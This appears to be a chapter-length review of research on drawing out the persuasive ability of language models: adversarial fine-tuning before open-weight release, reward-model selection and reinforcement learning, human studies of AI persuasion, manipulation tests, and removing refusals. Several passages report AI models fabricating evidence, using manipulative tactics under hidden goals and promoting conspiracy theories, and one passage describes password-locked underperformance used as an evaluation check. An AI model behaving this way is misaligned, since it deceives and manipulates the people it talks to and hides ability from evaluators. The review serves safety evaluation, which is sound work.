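OpenAI also asked outsiders to check its method, and adopted nine of the 17 recommendations METR (2025) made. One of the nine made the simulated attack stronger. METR asked for training material closer to the test on published lab procedures, so OpenAI added procedures with deliberate mistakes for the model to find. METR cared about that test because o3 had beaten the experts on the other three biology tests, so the judgement that a model was below High might depend on it.

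When METR asked what would count as High, OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders can see that the trained copy was generally weaker than o3, but they can't check how far either model was from that level. The review was also narrow, because OpenAI wanted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days and did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR's nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI approval over the published review. METR removed one reference to an earlier draft of the paper at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change.

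### Making worst-case tests a condition of release

Few developers followed OpenAI's example at first. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. They argued that developers need these tests because safeguards are easy to remove. Even if a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, an attacker might need only a few minutes and tens of dollars to overcome its safeguards. They were unsure how much the difficulty of getting suitable training data would hinder attackers. That difficulty could matter more for persuasion than for hacking, because hacking challenges are free to download, while records of conversations that changed people's minds are much rarer.

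The Chinese developer Z.AI and the AI safety organisation Concordia AI published rules for open-weight releases in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which treats worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before release. Under the framework, developers should judge a model by what a well-resourced outsider could get out of it. What ordinary users could get out of it matters less, since one skilled team can remove the safeguards and post the result for everyone else to download.

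The framework also sets "red lines", outcomes so bad that a developer should suspend the release. These cover large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, as well as biology and cyberattacks. Together, the two rules imply that a developer should fine-tune a copy of the model for persuasion before releasing the weights. But the example Tse and colleagues give of such testing comes from biology and cybersecurity. They also write that such tests give tighter upper bounds on what attackers could achieve, though these are still only estimates.

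### Where persuasion differs

In a hacking challenge, a program can instantly check whether the model has found the right string. Longer biology answers take more judgement to mark, but OpenAI had another model mark them against a detailed rubric, after checking that its marks agreed with an expert's. Automatic marking makes training by trial and error practical. Greenblatt and colleagues ran 50 rounds in one version of their reinforcement learning, with 640 answers in each round, for a total of 32,000.

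If each of those answers were instead a ten-minute conversation with a paid listener, the training would take about 5,300 hours of listeners' time. At $15 an hour, that would cost $80,000, which an attacker with a seven-figure budget could afford and which is trivial for a large AI company. The delay may be a bigger problem, because all the conversations in one round have to finish before the next round can begin. At one round a day, the training would take seven weeks.

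People are also noisy judges. The string in a hacking challenge is either right or wrong, whereas a listener's rating may move because of the argument, a passing mood or a careless click. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group to have a good chance (80%) of detecting a real difference between two models:

people per group ≈ 16 × s² / d²

Here s is the standard deviation of people's ratings, a measure of how widely they vary, and d is the difference in percentage points. If s is 20, the lab needs about 400 people per group when training has added 4 points, and 1,600 when it has added 2. Labs usually improve their training through many small adjustments, and comparing ten versions of a method at that precision would require 16,000 people.

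A lab can save time and money by replacing most of the human listeners with a reward model or another language model, either of which can score thousands of replies in an hour. But training will then make the model better at getting high scores, which is only partly the same as persuading people. If a simulated listener gives too much credit for statistics, the model will learn to use too many of them, and its score will keep rising after its effect on real people has levelled off. Wallace and colleagues had a similar worry about hacking challenges, where a model could score well by looking up the answers, but they could check which websites it visited. To find out whether a model has merely learned to exploit flaws in a simulated listener, a lab has to test it on people.

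A lab can collect plenty of ordinary conversations in which somebody changed their mind a little, but the experiment with Llama's answers suggests that training a model to imitate more and more mediocre examples won't bring out its best. Of the tasks Greenblatt and colleagues used, critiquing code is the most like arguing a case. On that task, reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden ability, while imitation fell short. If persuasion is similar, labs will need reinforcement learning and therefore a good way to score replies.

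Persuasion is easier to test directly than biological risk. Most biology tests use harmless substitutes, since nobody can ethically check whether a novice could make a pathogen with a model's help. A persuasion study measures changes in real people's views, even if they are paid volunteers discussing a topic someone else chose. If a trained copy shifts the views of a large group of new listeners by 12 points, the lab has fairly direct evidence of what the model can do.

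A small shift is harder to interpret, because noisy ratings, a misleading scorer and mediocre examples all tend to leave the copy less persuasive than it could have been. A low score after persuasion training is therefore less reassuring than a low score after training on hacking. A lab could estimate how much persuasive ability the training fails to bring out by using the password method, which METR's guidelines mention as a check on evaluations. The lab would take a copy already known to be persuasive, train it to argue feebly unless the prompt contained a password, and ask a second team to recover the lost ability without the password. If the team recovered only half, the lab would know not to put much trust in a low score from the same method on a new model. The check would need another few hundred listeners, and it would require building a persuasive model first.

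## Experiments that trained models to persuade

The largest public test of persuasion post-training is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which Hackenburg and colleagues released as a preprint in July 2025 and published in *Science* that December. They ran three experiments with 42,357 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The published total of 76,977 participants includes some people more than once.

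All participants were UK adults who answer surveys for pay. The models argued, for example, that police should be allowed to use live facial recognition in public. Participants could collect their fee after two turns, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Most of the control group chatted with a model about something harmless, such as dogs or working from home.

The researchers also randomly assigned the models different prompts. One told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, and seven others described particular strategies, such as telling stories or presenting facts. Most of the study's figures are therefore averages over good and bad prompts, and a tester who knew the best prompt would start from a higher score.

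### Imitation and selection

Hackenburg and colleagues first tested models without any persuasion training, which gave them conversations to use as training data. They then tried two kinds of persuasion post-training. The first used supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations to train models to imitate them. For the second, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a listener's opinion would move. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect.

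They applied both methods to two open-weight Llama models from Meta, a small one with 8 billion weights and a large one with 405 billion. They could not fine-tune most of the closed models, so they used only selection on those. The table gives each model's effect in percentage points compared with the control group. The Llama results come from the second experiment and the others from the third.

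| Model | No persuasion training | Imitation | Selection | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 5.93 | 6.72 | 8.97 | 9.07 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights | 7.64 | 7.81 | 9.76 | 9.93 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 8.62 | – | 8.89 | – |
| Grok-3 | 9.05 | – | 9.66 | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.51 | – | 11.78 | – |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 11.76 | – | 12.74 | – |

Across the two Llama models, selection added 2.32 points. Imitation added 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance, and combining the methods did no better than selection alone. The small Llama gained the most, rising from about 6 points to 9. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 51%, matches the gain for this one model.

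Selection improved the closed models, which were among the most capable available in early 2025, much less. It produced no gain in the second experiment, which had under 700 people for each version of each model. In the third, which had larger groups, the gain was 0.80 points. Across both experiments, the gain averaged 0.63 points over a baseline of 9.8, or about 6%.

Fine-tuning the small Llama's own weights did little to make it more persuasive. It matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when a reward model, itself a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, picked its replies. This is narrower than Hackenburg's claim in a University of Oxford press release, *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". Someone working entirely on their own computer would probably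 have to use a small model to pick the replies, and the study doesn't show how persuasive the small Llama would have been with one.

Imitation may have failed because the examples came from models that nobody had trained to persuade. Even a perfect imitator would have learned only to argue as well as an ordinary chatbot does in its better conversations. Some of the examples may also not have been very persuasive. The researchers allowed for people's starting views and backgrounds when they chose them, but one person's change of mind is a noisy measure of persuasiveness, because some people would have changed their minds whatever the model wrote. Greenblatt and colleagues found something similar in programming and mathematics, where training on mediocre answers recovered only part of a model's hidden ability. A lab that tried only supervised fine-tuning on the small Llama would have concluded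 that training hardly matters and missed an increase of 3 points.

### Why selection helps less when replies are alike

A reward model can choose only among the replies that the persuading model drafts. If all 12 drafts make the same case in slightly different words, the choice hardly matters. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the small gains on frontier models, whose replies may be more consistent because of their developers' post-training.

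A simplified calculation treats each conversation as a single choice among several drafts. Suppose the drafts' true effects on the listener follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Then the average gain from sending the draft with the highest score is:

expected gain = m × r × s

Here s is the standard deviation of the drafts' true effects, in percentage points, and r is the correlation between those effects and the reward model's scores, which is 0 for a useless reward model and 1 for a perfect one. The number m is how many standard deviations above the mean the best draft would lie, on average, if the drafts were random draws. It depends only on the number of drafts and is about 1.63 for 12 drafts.

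Suppose a hypothetical model's drafts vary a lot, with s equal to 5 points, and the reward model is mediocre, with r equal to 0.3. Selection then adds 1.63 × 0.3 × 5, or about 2.4 points. If a more polished model's drafts have an s of only 1.5 points, selection with the same reward model adds 1.63 × 0.3 × 1.5, or about 0.7 points. These gains are close to what the study found for the Llama models and the frontier models, but many other combinations of r and s would fit just as well.

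The gain grows slowly with more drafts. m rises to 1.87 with 20 drafts and to 2.51 with 100, so eight times as much drafting raises the gain by about half. The third experiment's use of 20 drafts therefore can't explain why it found a gain on frontier models when the second did not, since the extra drafts would only raise a gain of 0.7 points to 0.8. The second experiment's groups were small enough that chance could account for the rest of the difference.

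A reward model good enough to double r to 0.6 would also double the gain. So the frontier models' small gains might come from drafts that are too alike, from a reward model that ranks them poorly, or from both. The experiment measures only the overall gain and can't separate these causes. A lab would want to know which it was, because if the reward model was the weak point, a determined outsider could build a better one and get more out of the same frontier model. If the drafts were too alike, the outsider would have to get the model to write more varied replies or train its weights.

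Another explanation is that frontier models already change people's opinions almost as much as any conversation could. The results don't particularly support this. In the third experiment, selection increased persuasiveness most for GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o, which were already the most persuasive models. But the differences in gain between models are small enough to be due to chance.

Hackenburg and colleagues consider their result a likely lower bound on how much selection can increase persuasion, because the reward model compared only replies written under the same prompt. Reinforcement learning could increase it further, because it changes what the model drafts. In the invented example, one round of training might raise the average draft by up to 2.4 points, and the next round would start from there. The gains would continue until the drafts became too alike or the model had learned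 to get high scores from the reward model without persuading anyone.

### Scale, prompting and personalization

The study's design makes it possible to compare persuasion training with other ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | 3.50 |
| Selection, on the Llama models | 2.32 |
| Best prompt instead of "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
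| Ten times as much computation in pretraining | 1.59 |
| Selection, on frontier models | 0.63 |
| Information about the listener | 0.43 |
| Imitation, on the Llama models | 0.26 (could be chance) |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers had given them all the same basic chat training. The large Llama took about 50 times as much computing to pretrain as the small one and was 1.7 points more persuasive. Selection made the small one 3 points more persuasive. Among models that companies had trained further using their own methods, size was not reliably related to persuasiveness.

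The biggest difference in the table comes from OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o, not from training by Hackenburg and colleagues. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. The researchers treat the two versions as the same size, so they attribute the difference to post-training, although outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed. This gain from ordinary product development was more than five times the average gain from selection. It is the study's best evidence that further training of a frontier model's weights can have a large effect on persuasion, whether or not anybody intends it. A test of the August version would have greatly underestimated how persuasive GPT-4o was by March.

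The most effective prompt told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. Its average effect was 10.6 points, 27% more than that of the basic instruction to be persuasive. Some strategies with a good reputation among campaigners did worse than the basic instruction, including moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which starts by drawing out the listener's views. These strategies may still work well for human canvassers, since people might respond differently to sympathetic listening from a chatbot.

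Personal information about the listener made little difference. The researchers tried describing the listener in the prompt, fine-tuning on conversations that included such details, and giving the details to the reward model, but no method added as much as 1 point. This is some evidence against the worry that chatbots could become much more persuasive by exploiting what they know about each voter, at least in a single short conversation about politics.

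To estimate what all the methods could achieve together, the researchers used a statistical model to predict which conversations would be most persuasive from their settings alone, such as the model, the prompt and the post-training. They then measured the actual effect of the top 500, which was 15.9 points overall and 26.1 points among people who had started out disagreeing. The overall effect was 69% larger than the study's average of 9.4 points. But that average includes weak prompts and older models, which a competent tester would not have settled for. The newer GPT-4o with selection averaged 12.7 points across all the prompts.

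How long the extra persuasion lasts is unknown. A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained. That follow-up covered only conversations with the ordinary model, so the additional 3 points from selection may fade faster or more slowly than the rest.

### The fall in accuracy

The researchers used GPT-4o to pick out 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, then used a version of it with web search to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate.

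The more persuasive versions of a model tended to be less accurate:

- Selection reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points on the Llama models.
- The newer GPT-4o had a share 12.5 points lower than the older one.
- Telling the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on facts reduced its share from 78% to 62%.

In the 500 most persuasive conversations, the models made an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of which were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across the whole study. A person in one of the most persuasive conversations therefore read roughly seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation. Imitation, by contrast, raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points and left persuasion about the same.

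The false claims may not be what made the models persuasive. Models were more persuasive when they made more claims of any kind, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim. *How do AI models persuade?*, by the UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the study, suggests that a model making a great many claims may run out of reliable facts and fall back on weaker ones. The data are consistent with this. After accounting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign in any of the three experiments that inaccurate ones added to the effect.

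They also tested the idea directly by telling the large Llama to make up evidence whenever a lie would work better than the truth. It was no more persuasive than when they told it to present facts. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the two groups of participants read almost equally accurate arguments. The result is therefore weak evidence about a model that lies fluently and often, which might have a different effect.

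The number of claims doesn't fully explain why selection worked either. With the reward model, the Llama models made 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that would account for about a third of a point of the total 2.32-point gain. The reward model was probably also selecting for something else, perhaps the relevance of the facts or how well a reply answered the listener's last objection. A lab that trains a copy would learn more by having people read the transcripts than by looking at the score alone.

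### Training on likes

Social media data is cheaper to collect than political conversations with paid volunteers, and there is far more of it. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2025) used this data to build a set of tests called PersuasionBench. The paper was presented at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference.

Companies often post nearly the same message twice within a few weeks in different words, and one version gets many more likes. The account, audience and product are the same, so the wording probably accounts for some of the difference. The researchers, who work at the software company Adobe, collected 1.57 million such pairs from the posts of about 10,000 businesses on Twitter (now X). They then used supervised fine-tuning to teach a small model to turn the less popular version into something like the more popular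 one. Training the model on another model's explanations of why one version might have done better also helped.

On Singh and colleagues' measures, the fine-tuned model outperformed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were between 13 and 100 times larger. The improvement carried over to web pages and debates. The researchers argue that laws that single out models by training compute will therefore fail to cover some persuasive models.

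Imitation worked here, unlike in the Levers study. One difference is that each example showed the model a weaker message next to a stronger one, so it could learn what separated them. Another is that this study based success on likes. A like shows that a follower of the company enjoyed a post, but people like jokes and pretty pictures without changing their minds. Nobody could collect real likes for the new messages, so the researchers relied on similarity to the post that had done better, another model's predictions and human judges. A model could do well on all three measures and still be unable to persuade a sceptic to support a congestion charge.

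Most of the models that Singh and colleagues tested were quite good at writing persuasive posts but barely better than chance at predicting which of two posts had received more likes. That would make r close to zero in the calculation above. A lab probably can't use an ordinary chatbot as the reward model by asking it which reply is more persuasive, and would need to train one on records of what persuaded people.

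### Reinforcement learning with simulated listeners

Several research groups have avoided the cost of human listeners by training against another language model, which can report its opinion after every message.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) based its training on an economic theory called Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender who can't lie decides what information to reveal to a rational listener. Suppose 30 out of 100 investment funds are good, and an investor will buy a fund only if it is at least 50% likely to be good. Without any information, she buys none. If an adviser tells her which funds are good, she buys those 30. If the adviser instead recommends all 30 good funds and 30 of the bad ones, she buys 60, because each recommended fund is 50% likely to be good. The investor loses nothing by following the advice, even if she knows how the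 adviser chooses.

In the experiment, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters argued for controversial claims, and a Llama with 8 billion parameters gave its position on a seven-point scale from strongly oppose to strongly support. The first model was rewarded for how far that position moved. Training increased the average movement over three rounds of argument from 0.21 to 0.38 points, but made almost no difference when the model could send only one message. Even after training, the small model scored lower as a persuader than an 8-billion-parameter Llama without this training (0.42), GPT-4o (0.62) and DeepSeek-R1 (1.27).

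Cheng and You also tested the trained model on listeners that weren't used in training. When the listener was a model from the French company Mistral, training raised the movement from 1.34 to as much as 1.67, which suggests that the persuader had learned more than how to exploit one listener. But even before training, the persuader moved the Mistral model six times as far as it moved the Llama, so the choice of listener made a much larger difference than training did with either one. The researchers had 45 people check whether the simulated listener changed its opinion in a plausible way, but they did not test whether the trained model could persuade people.

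Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) tested stronger training in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, using records of 1,221 criminal cases heard at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913. One model played the prosecutor and was given a fixed list of evidence. Another played a juror, who began with a 10% probability of voting to convict in the harder version of the task. Before training, a prosecutor with 4 billion weights raised this probability by 49 percentage points on average, and one with 8 billion weights raised it by 37. After training, both raised it by 86 points.

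That left the juror at about 96% on average over 100 test cases. The strength of the evidence must have varied widely between real trials, so a prosecutor who wins almost every time has probably found a weakness in this particular juror. The result doesn't show that reinforcement learning can double a model's effect on people.

Training also increased the prosecutors' fabricated claims from about one per case to more than six. The reward depended almost entirely on the juror's final belief and did not explicitly favour fabrication, but made-up evidence was among the tactics associated with larger shifts in belief, along with honest ones such as logical argument. The fabrication carried over to conversations in which the model played a nutritionist or someone selling a house. As training went on, the models also became worse at recognising their own inventions as false, so not all of them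 were deliberate lies. Wei and colleagues got the best balance between honesty and persuasion by combining guidance on acceptable tactics with penalties for the others, but found the trade-off difficult to manage.

These results look different from those of the Levers study, where false claims gave no detectable advantage with human listeners. The two settings are too different for a firm comparison, because a prosecutor with a short list of evidence has more to gain from inventing some. But if simulated jurors are more gullible than people, this kind of training will partly teach a model to fool other models.

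Other researchers are working on the training methods. A single reward at the end of a conversation doesn't show which of the model's remarks affected the outcome. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) instead reward the model throughout the conversation, using the internal state of the simulated listener, which is available only because the listener is a program. In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use reinforcement learning to choose among 27 persuasive strategies at each turn, optionally taking into account an estimate of the listener's personality.

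### How large the elicitation gap is

In the Levers study, persuasion post-training increased the persuasive effect of the small Llama by 51%, the large Llama by 28% and frontier models by about 6%. A safety margin that assumed training would double the effect of prompting would have been more than enough for every model in the study.

Model size can't fully explain these figures. The large Llama took about as much computing to pretrain as GPT-4o, according to the estimates that Hackenburg and colleagues use, yet selection added 2.1 points to the large Llama and had an effect on the older GPT-4o that was too small to distinguish from zero. The two models differed in their earlier post-training. The researchers had given the Llama only some basic practice at conversation, while GPT-4o had been through all of OpenAI's post-training. METR found something similar when it tried to improve GPT-4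 at programming tasks, and concluded that competent fine-tuning leaves less for others to add.

If this explanation is right, the 51% figure may not apply to many of the open-weight models that companies release now. Developers put models such as gpt-oss through extensive post-training before release, so selection might add as little to them as it did to GPT-4o. This would need to be tested, but the test would be fairly cheap because the method doesn't change the model's weights.

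There are better reasons to think the 6% figure is too low. It comes from one method, which can only choose among replies the model would have written anyway. The frontier models in the study are also from 2024 and early 2025, and much more capable ones have replaced them. OpenAI's own update made GPT-4o over a third more persuasive, so changing a frontier model's weights can evidently increase its persuasiveness more than selecting among its replies did.

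None of these experiments used reinforcement learning to make a frontier model more persuasive and then tested the result on people. The studies that did use reinforcement learning worked with small models and simulated listeners. In the Levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict changes of opinion from recorded conversations, and used it only to choose replies. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) mistakenly describes that reward model as a product of reinforcement learning.

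A lab setting a safety margin for a new frontier model therefore has little evidence to use. Suppose the model has an effect of 12 points with ordinary prompting. A margin based on selection alone would put the worst case at about 12.8 points. Another improvement like the one between the two versions of GPT-4o would take it to 15.5. No public figure exists for reinforcement learning aimed at persuasion, which a well-funded propagandist with access to the weights would probably try.

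## Tests of persuasion on models not trained for it

Without training a model to persuade, a lab can give it the best prompts it knows, remove its refusals and measure how far it shifts people's views. The result is a lower bound on how persuasive the model could become. If that result already exceeds the level at which the lab would add safeguards, testing a more persuasive copy would not change the decision to add them.

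### Ordinary models against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models not trained to persuade with people who argue professionally or competitively. In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or a model. Three of the experiments concerned ten UK policy positions. The researchers measured persuasion as the percentage-point shift relative to a control group that chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

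The models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 from Anthropic, ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Grok 4.20 from xAI and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google. The researchers steered them with prompts and don't report training them to persuade. For the policy debates, the researchers used the fact-heavy strategy that had worked best in the Levers study. The companies' post-training may still have made the models more persuasive, as OpenAI's updates apparently did for GPT-4o.

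All the human persuaders except the ordinary online workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000, which gave them good reason to try hard. The debaters, four of whom were world champions, also chose the issues that everyone argued about.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
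| 19 professional canvassers | 7 days' notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | about 8 more hours | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters is based only on AI conversations from the same experiment. By that measure, the debaters had trailed by 6.0 points before coaching. The coaching tool let them chat with the AI that had beaten them, see how the researchers had prompted it, and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could be due to chance. The highest estimate for any individual human was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI average in those experiments.

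The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. The models' replies averaged 294 words and began arriving in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to roughly human length and speed, the models lost 4.2 points and did no better than the coached debaters.

The constrained models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, and the unconstrained ones made about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Listeners were poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

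These figures give a rough idea of how much training might add by getting models to make more claims. Tripling the number of claims was associated with a gain of 4.2 points. If the pattern continued, another 4.2 points would take about 114 claims. At the models' usual number of words per claim, that is nearly 6,000 words, far more than most people could read in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. So training that only taught a model to say more would soon stop making it more persuasive. Training might still teach it to choose better claims, but a prompted test can't measure how much that would add.

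In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity Save the Children. Claude's prompt focused on what donations achieve, an approach that earlier research had found effective at getting people to act. After the conversation, listeners could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. This is evidence that a prompted model can affect behaviour as well as survey answers, though the sums were small.

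The comparison was limited to text, which suits a language model. The researchers also disabled pasting to keep AI-written text out of the conversations, so the humans could not use prepared answers. Canvassers might do better face to face, and friends or doctors might do better with people who already trust them.

### Attempted and successful manipulation

Google DeepMind measures manipulation in two ways. Efficacy is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour, and propensity is how often the model uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work.

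Akbulut and colleagues measured both for Gemini 3 Pro, in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The topics were public policy, finance and health. The researchers randomly assigned about a third of the participants to each of three groups:

- In the "explicit steering" group, people talked with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
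- In the "non-explicit steering" group, the model had a hidden goal but instructions not to deceive anyone or invent information.
- The comparison group read flashcards that favoured one side.

The model had not been trained to persuade, and people had at least five exchanges with it. Using a scale from 0 to 100, the researchers recorded whether people moved further towards the side they already favoured or crossed the midpoint to the other side. They also offered people a chance to act. In the finance studies, for example, people divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then ask to see a financial adviser or stake part of a bonus on their choice.

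| Topic | Beliefs | Agreeing to a further step | Committing money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both prompts beat the flashcards | Both prompts beat the flashcards | No clear difference |
| Finance | Both prompts beat the flashcards | No clear difference | Both prompts beat the flashcards |
| Health | Explicit steering changed more people's side; non-explicit steering strengthened fewer people's views than the flashcards did | No clear difference | No clear difference |

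The health results may reflect the flashcards as much as the model. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group, and they were more persuasive than the cards on the other topics. The same model could look less persuasive when compared with better flashcards.

To measure propensity, the researchers used another language model to look for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency, in the conversations about public policy. They had checked its judgements against those of human annotators. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. But on public policy, the two kinds of steering did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or got them to act.

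Some tactics may have backfired. People were less likely to be persuaded when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it disparaged other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when a listener was already resisting. Still, a lab can't measure how dangerous a model is by counting its manipulative tactics.

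Propensity can also vary from one setting to another. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) ranked six leading models by how often they behaved manipulatively in six settings, from negotiations to tasks the models carried out as agents. The rankings from different settings were almost unrelated on average, with a mean correlation of 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A model's instructions and incentives mattered most when it could gain by misrepresenting what it would do later, while the difficulty of the task mattered most when it could gain by misrepresenting a fact. A low rate of manipulation in one setting is therefore weak evidence of a low rate in another.

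Akbulut and colleagues found a similar problem with efficacy, which differed significantly between India and the two Western countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. For example, Indian participants were more willing to commit money on health and public policy, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. A lab that tests a model only on British views about politics could miss its effect on Indian patients or American investors.

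The choice of prompt may also have made Gemini less persuasive than it could have been. Neither instruction, as Akbulut and colleagues describe them, was the fact-heavy one that Hackenburg and colleagues used. A lab interested in manipulation has reason to test manipulative prompts, but someone running an influence campaign would use whatever worked. A test can therefore underestimate how persuasive prompting alone could make a model.

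### Removing a model's refusals

A prompted test can also fail because the model doesn't fully comply with the prompt. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tried an option between prompting and elicitation training in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They used a version of GPT-4o that was further trained to remove almost all of its safeguards, but they describe no training to make it more persuasive.

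Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true. A model then argued either for or against it. In one conversation, the ordinary GPT-4o used made-up evidence to argue that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour, and the person's rating rose from 49% to 99%. After a second conversation corrected the false claims, the rating fell to 10%.

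The researchers ran four studies with 3,996 Americans. The table covers the conversations in which they asked the model to argue for the theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it tried to | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with refusals removed | 97% | +13.6 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | 97% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only true claims | 85% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 |
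| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 |

Removing GPT-4o's refusals made little difference, because the ordinary version hardly ever refused. The estimated gain was 1.7 points, with a margin of error from -0.4 to 3.9, so the true gain may have been nothing or as much as a third of the ordinary model's effect. The two versions were also tested on separately recruited groups of people, which makes a small difference harder to interpret.

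GPT-5.2, by contrast, argued against the conspiracy theory in most of the conversations where it was told to support it, and people ended up believing the theory less. The −14.0 result is evidence of persuasive ability, since the model moved people 14 points away from the theory. It also shows that GPT-5.2's safeguards worked against this prompt. To find out how well the model could promote a conspiracy theory, a lab would need to test a helpful-only version.

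The share of conversations in which a model tries to persuade is therefore an easy way to judge whether removing its refusals is worthwhile. If the share is close to 100%, as it was for Claude and GPT-4o, removing refusals will probably add little. If it is close to 20%, the score is almost no evidence of the model's ability. The share can still mislead, because a model could comply but argue less persuasively than it can.

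Willingness to lie was a poor guide to persuasiveness among the newer models. When promoting conspiracy theories, 41% of Claude's claims were false, compared with 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's, yet Claude had the largest effect. The instruction to use only true claims did make GPT-4o less persuasive, partly because it sometimes argued against the theory, but its effect also fell by about a third in conversations where it complied. It could still mislead people by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion.

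Costello and colleagues did not use a control group because earlier studies with the same design had found almost no change in people who discussed something unrelated. All the participants had chosen a theory they were unsure about, and committed sceptics might have been harder to persuade.

### What the companies have tested

In early 2025 OpenAI still treated persuasion as one of four categories of catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) is the safety report for deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports. The company used three persuasion tests:

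- In ChangeMyView, the model answered opinions posted on a Reddit forum of that name. Human raters compared its answers with persuasive ones that people had written. The model's answer had roughly an 80–90% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen human one.
- In MakeMePay, the model played a con artist and GPT-4o played someone who had just received $100. The con artist got a payment in 36% of conversations.
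- In MakeMeSay, the model tried to get GPT-4o to use a secret codeword without realising what the codeword was. It succeeded 24% of the time. GPT-4o did better in the same role, and the small model o3-mini succeeded 62% of the time.

Only ChangeMyView involved people, and the raters judged arguments about somebody else's opinion. The other two tests measure how well one model can fool another, which may be a poor guide to its effect on humans. The results also varied by test. Deep research wrote arguments about as well as OpenAI's other models but did much worse than o3-mini at the codeword game. OpenAI rated the persuasion risk as medium, which allowed it to release the model.

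OpenAI tested a version of deep research without the final safety training for other dangerous abilities, but did not report that version's scores for persuasion. In the deep research system card, OpenAI reasoned that the ordinary model already represented the "maximum capability elicitation" because it never refused the persuasion tasks. This doesn't follow, because a model that never refuses may still have abilities that its prompt fails to bring out. In the Levers study, selecting among replies made models more persuasive even when they already complied. The same system card more reasonably describes the results as likely lower bounds, and mentions fine-tuning as one way to draw out more capability.

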